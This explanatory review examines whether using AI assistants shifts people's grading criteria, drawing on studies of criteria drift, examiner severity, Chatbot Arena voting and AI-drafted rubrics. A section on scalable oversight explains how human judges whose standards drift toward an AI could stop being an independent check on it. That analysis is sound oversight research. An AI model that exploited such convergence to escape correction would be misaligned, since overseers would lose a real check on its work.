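# How AI assistants change the criteria people use to judge work

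## What evaluative criteria are and what counts as drift

People who grade essays, label data, review papers or check AI output now often work with an AI assistant, a system that proposes criteria, scores, labels or reasons while the person makes the final decision. A teacher might grade essays this way for two terms, then grade a batch alone in the third. She may have become faster or slower, and better or worse at spotting a weak argument. Separately, her own standard for a good essay may have changed, and may have moved toward the assistant's.

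*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models how people check and retain what they learn with AI help. It starts from a related question about ability, which is whether two people who reach the same correct answer with an assistant are equally able to judge months later without it. That question presupposes a correct answer, which most essays and research proposals lack. Two competent graders can disagree about an essay because they value different things in it, so what a grader values can change without the grader becoming worse at grading.

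### The parts of a standard

A person's evaluative criteria have three parts: which criteria count at all, how much each one counts in the overall judgement (its weight), and the lowest overall quality the person accepts as good enough (the threshold). A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a description of each score level. It may not match the criteria the grader uses, since a teacher may care about something her rubric omits or ignore a criterion it includes.

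The simplest formal model is a weighted sum. Let x_k be the score of a piece of work on criterion k and w_k the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. The overall score is then

S = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n = Σ w_k·x_k

and the person accepts the work if S ≥ T, where T is the threshold.

Suppose a grader scores essays out of 10 on only two criteria, originality (weighted 0.6) and clarity (weighted 0.4), and passes any essay with a weighted score of at least 6.5. Essay A gets 9 for originality and 4 for clarity, and Essay B gets 4 for originality and 9 for clarity. A scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0 and passes, while B scores 6.0 and fails. The grader then starts working with an assistant that weights originality at 0.2 and clarity at 0.8. Over some months, her own weights move halfway toward the assistant's, to 0.4 and 0.6.

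| Essay (originality, clarity) | Grader at the start (0.6, 0.4) | Grader after moving halfway (0.4, 0.6) | Assistant (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 4) | 7.0, pass | 6.0, fail | 5.0, fail |
| B (4, 9) | 6.0, fail | 7.0, pass | 8.0, pass |

Both verdicts reverse, though neither the essays nor her reading of them has changed, since she would still give A a 9 for originality. A smaller change in the weights would also reverse the verdicts. If w is the weight on originality, A scores 4 + 5w and B scores 9 − 5w, so both score 6.5 when w = 0.5. Once w has moved slightly more than a quarter of the way from 0.6 to 0.2, she fails A and passes B. The example depends on essays that are strong on one criterion and weak on the other. An essay with 8 for both scores 8 under any weights, so a test that used only such essays would miss the change.

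Moving the threshold can change how many essays pass, but only changing the weights or the list of criteria can change their order. If the grader keeps her original weights and lowers T to 6.0, both essays pass; if she raises it above 7.0, both fail. No threshold will fail A and pass B, because A still outscores B.

The list of criteria changes if, for example, the assistant keeps commenting on the use of sources and the grader adopts this as a third criterion with a weight of 0.2, scaling the other two down in proportion. If essay A has a 3 for sources, its overall score falls from 7.0 to 6.2 and it fails. The list is worth keeping separate from the weights, although a missing criterion could formally be treated as one with a weight of zero. A grader can gradually raise the weight of a criterion she already uses, such as clarity, but she can't give any weight to the use of sources until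 she thinks of it or someone suggests it.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used this kind of model in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They had scientists rate research ideas on eight dimensions and on overall quality, then inferred the weights by regressing the overall rating on the eight scores. They separated leniency, a shift in the absolute ratings, from the relative importance of the dimensions. A change in leniency has the same effect as a change in the threshold, because a grader who adds half a point to everything passes the same essays as one who lowers T by half a point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear sum may miss interactions between criteria. For example, it misses vetoes, such as a teacher's rule that plagiarised essays fail whatever their other merits.

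### Criteria drift and drift toward the assistant

The nearest established term is criteria drift. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for how developers changed their criteria while grading a large language model's outputs with EvalGen, a prototype that suggests evaluation criteria. The developers added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two developers first required all the names extracted from a text to be proper nouns, then decided that only most of them had to be. In the weighted sum, a reinterpreted criterion is a new criterion with an old name. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for users adjusting their standards as they see new outputs.

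Neither definition requires criteria to change in a particular direction. Shankar and colleagues attribute drift to grading itself, because people need criteria to grade, and grading helps them find out what their criteria are. They compare this with instructors who update a rubric as common errors turn up, and they doubt that criteria would settle even with more time. Criteria drift can therefore happen without an AI assistant, for example when a teacher's criteria change as she grades a set of essays.

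A person's criteria drift toward the assistant when using it moves their own list, weights or threshold closer to the assistant's standard. A grader who responds to an assistant's heavy weighting of clarity by insisting more on originality has changed her criteria, but away from the assistant's. Evidence that people revise their criteria while they grade therefore does not establish drift toward the assistant, even if an assistant was present throughout. Such drift is not bad by definition, because a grader who comes to give clarity more weight may have undervalued it before. Who has the authority to decide whether she did is a separate question.

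### What can pass for drift

Suppose the grader would fail essay B on her own, but passes it after seeing that the assistant did. She may have deferred, which means accepting the assistant's verdict on a case without changing her own standard. *Verification Learning Theory* describes the extreme form, in which a task asks only for a verdict and someone who trusts the assistant can copy its answer without reading the evidence. That person agrees with the assistant every time, but her standard may be the same as before. A grader who only deferred would still fail essay B if she graded it next month without the assistant.

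Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to move towards a number or label seen beforehand. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 as a shortcut people use to estimate under uncertainty, and it can occur even when the number has nothing to do with the question. If the assistant shows its 5.0 for essay A before the grader has scored it, she may give the essay a 6.3, below her line, instead of a 7.0. Unlike a grader who defers, she has done her own scoring, and her weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. One shifted score is not evidence of drift, though hundreds might change her sense of what a 7 looks like, in which case anchoring would be a cause of drift.

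People also rate the same work differently at different times. Zhang and colleagues had each scientist rate one unchanged research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The ratings varied so much that one person's rating had to change by more than about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 before the change could confidently be called real. If a grader gives essay A a 7 in March and a 6 in June, having used an assistant in between, the drop may be only this random variation. If the variation is symmetrical, half of it will go in the assistant's direction by chance. Averaging over many people removes much of the problem, so usable evidence can come from groups but not from single graders.

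Learning also differs from drift, because it corrects the scores x_k rather than changing the weights, the threshold or the list of criteria. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked factual claims without assistance were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave of experiments and 82.7% of the time in the third, when the same pool of raters had more practice. Raters can improve in this way without changing their idea of what makes a claim true. Similarly, a grader may learn from an assistant to notice an original point in a clumsy paragraph, and raise that essay's originality score from 5 to 7 without changing her weights.

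Accuracy alone does not show whether people have become better at telling good work from bad or have only shifted their threshold. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues make this point in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) about an experiment on diagnostic learning by Cabitza and Vicente. Cabitza and Vicente found that later unaided accuracy differed with the kind of AI support people had received, and took this as a sign that knowledge had transferred. A shifted threshold could produce the same result. For example, a grader might have 100 essays, of which 90 deserve to pass. If she passes 72 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones, she is right 80 times. If she then becomes more lenient and passes 81 of the good ones and 4 of the bad ones, she is right 87 times. Her accuracy rises because most of the essays deserve to pass, even though she tells good essays from bad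 no better than before.

### What the evidence has to show

To establish drift toward the assistant, a study has to ask people to judge the same items before and after they use the assistant, both times without its help. It also needs a comparison group that doesn't use the assistant, and it has to show that people's judgements moved in the assistant's direction.

Unaided judgement means judgement with no assistant output in view, so the person has no verdict to defer to and no displayed score to sway them. But testing people unaided does not by itself show that they have changed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that people may do worse without a useful tool simply because the tool is missing. The test must also measure people's criteria. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, 85 of them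 with an AI at first, and then everyone worked alone. Those who had used the AI solved 76% of the final problems on average, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped more of them. This is a sound test of skill and persistence, but it does not show what either group would have accepted as good work.

People have to judge the same items before and after using an AI because, if the essays are new, lower grades could mean either a stricter grader or weaker essays. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks and found that their unaided accuracy after sessions with an AI declined over that time. The items were new each time, which suits a test of general skill but makes it hard to tell whether people's standards had changed. *Verification Learning Theory* appears to describe the same study and adds that it had no comparison group. However,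 people may remember repeated items, and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out an effect of familiarity in their data.

The comparison group is needed because standards and skills change even without an assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters working without assistance gained more than seven points between waves. A before-and-after study of assisted raters alone might have attributed a similar gain to the assistant. Suppose assisted graders' weight on originality falls from 0.60 to 0.40, while unassisted graders' weight falls from 0.60 to 0.55 over the same period. Only 0.15 of the assisted group's 0.20 fall might then be due to the assistant. Assignment to the groups should be random, because people who choose to use an assistant may already have been shifting toward its criteria.

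Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give this comparison a formal definition, which they call the skilling effect. At time t it is

λ_t = average of [Y_t(assistance up to t, none at t) − Y_t(no assistance at any time)]

where Y_t is the outcome of the decision that a person makes at t, and the average runs over the decision-makers. A negative value indicates that people decide worse after losing the assistant than they would have if they had never had it. Wang and Baiocchi have the quality of decisions in mind, but the same contrast works for a standard if one puts a weight or a threshold in the place of Y.

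A change in a grader's criteria counts as drift toward the assistant only if it brings them closer to the assistant's own standard, so identifying drift requires knowing that standard on the same task. Suppose the assistant gives originality a weight of 0.2. A grader whose weight goes from 0.6 to 0.4 has moved toward the assistant, while one whose weight goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has moved the same amount away from it. A study that reports only the size of the change would give the same result for both graders.

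Few studies meet all four conditions. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, published between January 2023 and June 2026, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of assistance changes with repeated exposure or lingers after its removal, although every trial exposed at least some people to the algorithm more than once. The count is approximate because an AI research tool did the search and first coding, and Wang, checking by hand, overrode its coding of this item 36 times. A trial that doesn't examine lingering effects cannot show a lasting change of standard, so at most about 51 of these trials could show one, and most of those were presumably designed to study something else. A study by Vicente and colleagues, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe it, comes closer than most to meeting the conditions.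 Medical trainees who had received AI advice reproduced the system's systematic bias in later decisions made without the advice. Their unaided judgement moved in the system's direction, but the task was diagnosis, where a bias is an error rather than a difference of taste.

### The bearing on oversight

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI work that is too hard or too plentiful to check unaided, often by using AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. The proposed methods all rely on human judgement. In debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer and a human judge decides. Recursive reward modelling builds a hierarchy of learned evaluators that ultimately rests on human judgement,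 according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Other protocols, discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), split a hard task into easier parts, have people check the parts, and combine those judgements to assess the whole. In a related approach, a person rates a model's work while a second model points out relevant considerations, which is very close to what a grading assistant does.

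All of this assumes that the human judgement is a check independent of the AI. If the judge's weights have moved to the assistant's 0.2 and 0.8, she and the assistant will agree on essays A and B, but their agreement is no evidence that clarity should count four times as much as originality. The experiment by Bowman and colleagues avoided this difficulty because it used multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so a judge who had absorbed the assistant's mistakes would have lost marks. Participants who questioned an unreliable chat assistant before answering scored higher than the assistant did, and higher than they had scored unaided. Open-ended work has no answer key. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so for now the concern applies mainly to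 experiments with these methods and to the ordinary human labels and ratings that developers already use to train their models.

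## How far human standards move without an assistant's advice

Examiners become harsher or more lenient as they work through a pile of scripts, even when they aren't using AI. People who read AI output without any advice on how to judge it also seem to change what they will accept. The size and direction of these shifts are the baseline for measuring any effect of an assistant.

### Markers over a marking season

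Examination boards worry about markers whose marking changes as they work, because a candidate's grade should not depend on when the script was marked. Boards track severity, the tendency to give lower marks than other markers would for the same work. Uniform severity acts like a higher threshold, and a board can correct it by adding marks to the marker's scripts, which is known as scaling. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) explains that scaling no longer works if the marking changes partway through.

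Markers of national qualifications such as A-levels attend a meeting that standardises their marking, then work through their scripts over two to three weeks. Senior examiners have tended to think that marking gets less accurate over those weeks. *Marking consistency over time* (Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, 2002), which describes this process, explains why that impression might be wrong. Supervisors are also under pressure late in the season, and they concentrate on the markers who worry them most, who may not be representative.

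The 2008 Key Stage 3 writing test, which pupils in England took at about 14, gives better evidence. At intervals, its markers marked check scripts for which a panel of expert examiners had set "true" marks. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, compares the two sets of marks. On the shorter of the two writing tasks, experienced markers began 0.4 of a mark too low on average, and new markers 0.9 too low. By the fifth check, the experienced markers had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark and the new markers by half a mark, so both groups had moved closer to the experts. Most of the other changes in severity were not statistically significant. The check scripts were few and probably unrepresentative, and the markers knew they could lose their jobs over poor results, so severity may have changed differently in unchecked marking.

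These markers moved toward an outside standard with no AI involved. If they had used an assistant that summer, and its marks had resembled the experts', a before-and-after study would have found them drifting toward the assistant. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found a related pattern. The severity of people scoring an examination essay moved toward the mean over five successive periods, though feedback about severity from their team leaders may have contributed. If an assistant's standard lies near the middle of the range, as it may well do, raters who converge on the middle for other reasons will also converge on the assistant's standard.

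Markers do not always converge or become more lenient. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews three studies of practical clinical exams, in which candidates pass through a series of short tasks called stations. In one study, scores rose by an average of 0.88% with each station. In another, they fell by 0.14% per station, and the last groups of candidates scored 3.27% lower than the first. The third found no general trend. All three relied on ordinary exam results, so the candidates might have changed rather than the examiners.

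In a study by Yeates and colleagues, examiners scored filmed performances between live ones during an exam for third-year medical students at Keele University. Some examiners saw a given film early in the session, and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the films averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. The filmed performances were the same at both times, so the examiners had become harsher. However, the live and filmed scores combined showed no such trend, which suggests that ordinary exam data can easily miss a change of this size.

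Evidence over longer periods is mixed. Pinot de Moira and colleagues cite a ten-year study by Lunz and O'Neill in which most judges kept to their own level of leniency despite retraining. But *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers a national English exam from 2002 to 2014, reports that individual raters were so unstable that they were difficult to predict from one year to the next. Even when raters change, the effect on candidates can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, with a net effect of less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long.

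Opposite changes on different traits come close to a change in what raters value, but a marker can score clarity more harshly than before and still give it the same weight. The statistical models that specialists use for ratings would not show a change of weight either. In the model that Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, propose, the odds that a rater gives a piece of work the score k rather than k − 1 follow from

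log odds = φ(θ − δ)

where θ is the quality of the work, δ rises with the rater's severity, and φ measures how sharply the rater tells good work from bad. Mignemi and colleagues let φ change over the course of the rating, as raters learn or tire, and they let a rater's bias depend on the piece of work that came before. But they assume that every item on the rating form measures a single underlying quality. The model has no term for a rater who comes to value clarity above originality.

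### The same idea, rated twice

Zhang and colleagues' study of research ideas can show whether raters change the weight they give each criterion, as well as how severely they judge. In each of two waves, 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University rated seven ideas on eight dimensions plus overall quality, for a total of 7,938 ratings. An AI system had generated six of the ideas. The seventh, the control, came from a published paper close to the researcher's own field, and the researchers did not know it would reappear in the second wave.

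Overall ratings of the control rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be chance, and whether it counts as significant depends on which outliers are removed. Individual ratings moved much more than the average. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had repeated their first rating exactly, was 0.586. A single rating had a typical error of 1.585 points. The difference between two ratings includes the error in each, so its typical error is √2 × 1.585 ≈ 2.24 points. Random error alone would keep 95% of differences within 1.96 × 2.24 ≈ 4.4 points, so a smaller change in one person's rating means little. Averaging over 63 people narrows the uncertainty to about 0.56 points either way. If a study of an assistant had the same number of raters and a single repeated item, it could therefore miss a half-point shift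 in leniency.

The weights have to come from the pattern of scores. Suppose an observer sees only the scores of a grader who weights originality at 0.6 and clarity at 0.4. She gives one essay 9 for originality, 4 for clarity and 7.0 overall, and another essay 4, 9 and 6.0. If w₁ and w₂ are her weights, then

9w₁ + 4w₂ = 7.0

4w₁ + 9w₂ = 6.0

and the only solution is w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4. Real people are less consistent, so the observer collects many more ratings than there are weights and chooses the weights whose predictions come closest to the overall ratings. That is how a regression recovers weights. To find out whether the weights changed between waves, Zhang and colleagues fitted one of the form

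overall rating = baseline + Σ β_k·x_k + wave × (shift + Σ γ_k·x_k) + error

where x_k is the score on dimension k and "wave" is 0 in the first wave and 1 in the second. The baseline differs from person to person. β_k is the weight of the dimension in the first wave, and γ_k is the change in that weight by the second.

Applicability and clarity had the largest weights. An increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with overall quality about 0.55 points higher. Originality had a weight of 0.44, and the degree to which an idea breaks with its field's usual approach had almost no weight. None of the eight changes in weight (γ_k) differed significantly from zero, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the researchers' priorities were stable.

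The data support this for the group over about three weeks, but not for individuals. Each person rated only seven ideas per wave, too few to estimate eight weights, and the regression assigns the same weights to everyone. If some researchers had started giving clarity more weight and others less, the group's weight could have stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues also asked people how much each dimension mattered to them, and scores combined using these stated weights predicted the overall ratings well. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any weighted average of the same eight scores would predict the overall ratings to some degree.

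A second part of the study shows what can happen when a developer treats one round of ratings as a fixed standard. Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first-wave ratings and used it to pick six new ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100. The researchers rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the old one, but their ratings of the unchanged control had risen by 0.44 over the same period. Subtracting each person's change on the control turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). On average, nearly half the ideas were in both selections. Without them, the raw gain was 0.57 points, and the same correction reduced it to a non-significant 0.12.

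Zhang and colleagues say the gain disappeared. But the correction rests on one idea per person, so the interval is wide and includes gains larger than the raw 0.29. The tuning may have helped, but nobody can tell from these ratings whether the selection was better or the raters were more generous.

It is also unclear why the researchers became more generous, if they did. The order of the ideas, the time of day and the gap between waves did not predict the change. A separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by only 0.13 points, which is weak evidence against the explanation that people simply got used to the form. No one had shown the researchers an AI's scores, but they had read a good deal of AI-generated work, which may have lowered the baseline against which they judged the control. They rated the AI ideas well below the control, so a lower baseline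 would make the control look better.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The idea of a shifting baseline comes from adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to the theory, people judge a thing against a reference that combines their past experiences of similar things. As they see better examples, the reference rises and an unchanged example looks worse. Allen Parducci's 1965 range-frequency theory similarly predicts that whether people call an example "good" or "poor" depends on where it falls among those they have seen. *Examiner seniority and experience are associated with bias*, an Australian study of clinical exams, invokes a similar process in which examiners merge the performances they have seen into a standard for later candidates. In that study, examiners who had run more of these exams marked communication skills more harshly.

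Treating the reference as a plain average simplifies the theory but shows how it works. A grader who reads 100 essays worth 6 on average, and then 100 worth 8, ends with a reference of 7. An essay worth 7 would have stood out after the first hundred but is now ordinary. But any one essay makes little difference. A single essay worth 9, read after the first hundred, would have raised the reference by only 0.03.

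AI output improved so quickly in 2023 and 2024 that the theory predicts a visible rise in people's standards for it. Detecting that rise requires people to judge the same output repeatedly. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report "cognitive drift" over three rounds of evaluating chatbot answers, as evaluators relied more on surface cues when the tasks became denser. But they deliberately changed the tasks and rating forms between rounds, so the evaluators might have behaved the same way in the first round if given the later tasks.

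Chatbot Arena came closer to a fixed test, largely by accident. On this public website a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous AI models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, took the votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were fixed versions, meaning dated snapshots that vendors publish as unchanging or models with fixed public weights. They describe the decision to reject both answers as

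"both are bad" if max(q_a, q_b) < r

where q_a and q_b are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r is the voter's threshold. With the pair of models held constant, the share of these votes should stay constant too, unless the voters, their prompts or the site change.

The share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs of models had at least fifty votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January, although they had chosen it less and less often in the first months of the data, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. If voters' threshold for an acceptable answer rose, they would reject more answers without ranking the models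 differently.

Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the August 2024 contests would score 78% against one from May 2023. The site-wide rejection rate alone shows neither the improvement in the models nor the rise in what people expected of them.

Harder prompts, changes to the voting page, or changes to how companies ran the models could produce the same rise on unchanged models. Chen and colleagues checked for each. The rise was 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn English prompts. It was 1.16 among pairs of models whose answers had stayed about the same length, which suggests that companies had not changed how they ran those models. The rise also continued during periods when the voting page did not change. However, the public log contains tags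 for each prompt's language and difficulty but not the prompts themselves, so Chen and colleagues could not compare verdicts on identical questions.

A change in who was voting, with enthusiasts arriving first and sceptics later, doesn't fully explain the rise in "both are bad" votes, because individual voters also became harsher. Among the 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, the share of these votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, and it rose by 2.30 points a month where the same identifier had judged the same pair more than a month apart. Later arrivals were also harsher from the start. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair. These voters had no recorded history on the site, so if exposure to better AI made them harsher, much of that exposure presumably happened elsewhere.

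Voters who met a strong model in one contest were not harsher in the next, as one would expect if people judge against a standard built up over long experience. Yeates and colleagues likewise found no contrast effect in the Keele exam, meaning that examiners did not give a performance lower marks because it followed strong ones. Earlier experiments with medical examiners had found a moderate contrast effect, so it may depend on the setting.

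Nearly all the models shared the rise, so it can be estimated from some of them and subtracted from others. Chen and colleagues did this for eighteen frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift using only pairs that excluded that model, then subtracted the shift from the model's results. The average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Testing organisations use the same principle when they have raters rescore old answers, which *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) calls trend scoring. They also use it when they track markers with benchmark essays, as in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT* (2007).

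The voter identifiers come from network addresses, which a household or an office can share, so part of the rise within "voters" may still reflect different people. Voters may have raised their threshold, r, or learned to notice more faults, which lowers q, and the votes can't distinguish between the two. The log also doesn't record how much AI output each voter had seen. The models' average strength rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as people's habit of using AI for serious work, would fit the data equally well. Exposure to better AI is a plausible cause of the harsher verdicts, but nobody has yet tested it by exposing people to stronger or weaker models and then having them judge the same saved answers.

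Even if exposure was the cause, the voters had not adopted an AI evaluator's criteria. The site showed them only answers, without scores, rubrics or reasons, and a person can become harder to please without agreeing with any model about what makes an answer good. The steady preference for stronger models also gives no sign that voters changed how they weighed their criteria, but this is weak evidence because a pooled share can hide opposite changes in different pairs, and a vote does not show which criteria decided it.

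Someone who grades with an assistant often sees both its advice and fluent AI-written text. If reading the text raises her standards, she will appear to move toward a strict assistant's standards even if its advice had no effect. If the assistant is lenient, the text would raise her standards while the advice lowered them, which could hide the effect of the advice. Separating the two effects requires a comparison group that reads the same AI-written text without the assistant's scores, criteria or reasons, because graders who see no AI output lack both the text and the advice.

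## Rubrics drafted by an assistant

The voters on Chatbot Arena saw only the answers they were judging. In many evaluation tools, an AI assistant proposes criteria before anyone has judged any work. The user describes the task, the assistant returns a list of criteria, and the user edits the list until it looks right. She then judges each piece of work against it. She considers every criterion on the list, but considers a missing one only if she happens to think of it.

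*WritingBench* (2025), a test of how well language models write, shows what a rubric drafted by a model looks like before anyone edits it. For each writing task, a model drafts exactly five criteria, each with a short name, a longer description and an explanation of the score levels. An evaluator scores the text on each criterion, and the overall score is the plain average, so each criterion has a weight of 0.2. Drafting the criteria can therefore also set their starting weights. A teacher who borrows a rubric like this and deletes one criterion raises the weight of each of the other four to 0.25, perhaps without meaning to.

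### How EvalGen works

EvalGen, the prototype in which Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift, is for developers who want to automatically check the outputs of a prompt they have written. The developer can ask for suggested criteria, write her own, or grade at least five outputs first. If she asks for suggestions, GPT-4 proposes pass-or-fail criteria based on her prompt, such as criteria for response length or tone. She can reword, delete or add criteria, and choose whether a short program or another LLM call checks each one.

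GPT-4 then writes candidate checks for every criterion. While it does so, the developer grades outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with her grades. A report card at the end shows two figures for the whole set of checks:

coverage = share of the outputs she graded bad that fail at least one check

false failure rate (FFR) = share of the outputs she graded good that fail at least one check

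Shankar and colleagues combine these into a single measure of how well the checks match her grades:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

Coverage could reveal a missing criterion. Suppose the developer rejects ten outputs, four of them only because they are condescending, and nothing on her list concerns condescension. If the checks catch the other six, coverage is 0.6, which might prompt her to look for what the checks are missing. But badly written checks would also lower coverage, so a low figure wouldn't by itself show that a criterion is missing. Coverage also can't reveal the gap unless she notices the condescension. If she is focused on length and format because they are on the list, she may grade those four outputs as good. She then rejects only six, the checks catch all six, and coverage is 1.

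Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that writes criteria and checks without asking anyone about the criteria. On a task of writing product descriptions, SPADE produced nine checks with coverage of 0.49, while EvalGen produced four with coverage of 0.73. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On a medical task, EvalGen's three checks did as well as SPADE's five, which included an unnecessary one for neutral tone. But the researchers supplied EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an ordinary user would edit a list. It does show that pruning helps, and pruning is the easier part of editing because a surplus criterion is visible on the screen.

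### Nine practitioners and their lists

Nine people who build products with LLMs then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They were given a prompt that told a model to extract up to three well-known people or things from a tweet, along with 100 outputs to check. Six began by having EvalGen generate criteria. One wrote a criterion and then asked for suggestions, and two graded five to ten outputs before asking. Participants usually removed some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own.

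Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by the suggestions. "I get writer's block when thinking about what assertions to write," one said. They were less happy with the checks that EvalGen built from the criteria. Asked whether the checks matched their grades, they gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

Five participants changed their criteria while grading, both by adding new ones and by reinterpreting existing ones. Two participants relaxed the proper-noun rule from all names to most after seeing what GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model they were grading, tended to produce. The assistant proposing criteria was GPT-4, so if it had suggested the rule, relaxing it moved them away from the assistant's standard. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hash sign in "#Nike" and others dropped it, and began to wonder what the hashtag rule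 should be. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

Some features of the tool encouraged participants to keep the first list, whatever its quality. They could not add a criterion while grading, but had to wait for the checks to finish running and then start again. They also tended to keep EvalGen's choice between a program and an LLM for each check, even in the rare cases where it looked poor, such as using an LLM to count words. The participants were experienced developers, so they probably kept the setting because it was already filled in.

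All nine participants saw suggestions, including the two who graded first, so their satisfaction has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have proposed roughly what they would have written themselves, given time. Or they may have adopted a mediocre list because it was in front of them, then judged it by criteria they had taken from it. Telling these apart requires a group that writes its lists without help, which this small qualitative study did not include.

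### The omission problem

A person can see a bad suggestion and reject it, but to notice a missing criterion, she has to think of it herself while reading a list that already looks complete. Later results may not alert her either. EvalGen shows them in a table with a row for each output and a column for each check, and one participant said this table "earns trust". A missing criterion has no column, so the table looks just as thorough when the list is incomplete.

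*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) compared lists made with and without AI suggestions, though the lists were of topics rather than criteria. Four policy experts listed the topics discussed in interviews with people who shape India's AI policy. Two received a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had drawn from the interviews, along with transcripts it had already labelled. The other two had no AI help. Each pair then merged its lists.

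| | With GPT-4's list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics each expert listed | 14 and 12 | 14 and 21 |
| Topics both experts listed | 6 | 8 |
| Distinct topics before merging | 20 | 27 |
| Topics after merging | 12 | 27 |

The aided experts spent most of their effort grouping or deleting GPT-4's topics, and rarely added any. The aided pair ended with 12 topics and the unaided pair with 27, but that gap exaggerates how much the suggestions narrowed what people thought of. Before merging, the counts were 20 and 27, and one unaided expert who listed 21 topics accounts for much of that difference. The rest of the gap appeared when the aided pair cut their list to 12 and the unaided pair kept everything. Some of that cutting was probably sensible, because GPT-4's topics were broad and often overlapped. Some of the difference may also come from the interviews, since each expert worked from an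 assigned one.

These figures show no sign that the suggestions made the aided experts more alike. The aided experts shared 6 of 20 topics and the unaided experts shared 8 of 27, or 30% each.

The next step provides better evidence of omission. All four experts discussed both lists and agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list covered 15 of these in some form. It missed civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia, all of which the unaided pair had considered important. Choi and colleagues suggest that the missing topics were subtle or specific to their context, and most did take up little of the text. But civil society advocacy had a coverage of 16.4% in the first set of interviews, so GPT-4 could also miss a prominent topic.

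The aided experts agreed to the final list, so they apparently considered the missing topics relevant once someone else had raised them. If all four experts had started from GPT-4's list, perhaps nobody would have raised them. Yet in the survey afterwards, all four said they preferred to work with LLM recommendations. By then, suggested labels had also made them much faster at working from a fixed list, so their answers reflect more than their experience with the topic lists. Even so, the survey is a reason not to treat the satisfaction of EvalGen's users as evidence that their lists were complete.

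Choosing criteria differs from identifying topics in ways that could make an assistant's influence weaker or stronger. A teacher who has marked essays for twenty years may be less likely to forget a criterion than a reader is to overlook a topic in an unfamiliar interview. But the reader can find the missed topic by rereading the interview, while the teacher can't learn from rereading an essay that originality ought to count. Expertise may not reduce the assistant's influence. *The LLM Effect* tested experts, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which gave suggested labels to crowdworkers, leaves open whether specialists would be influenced less.

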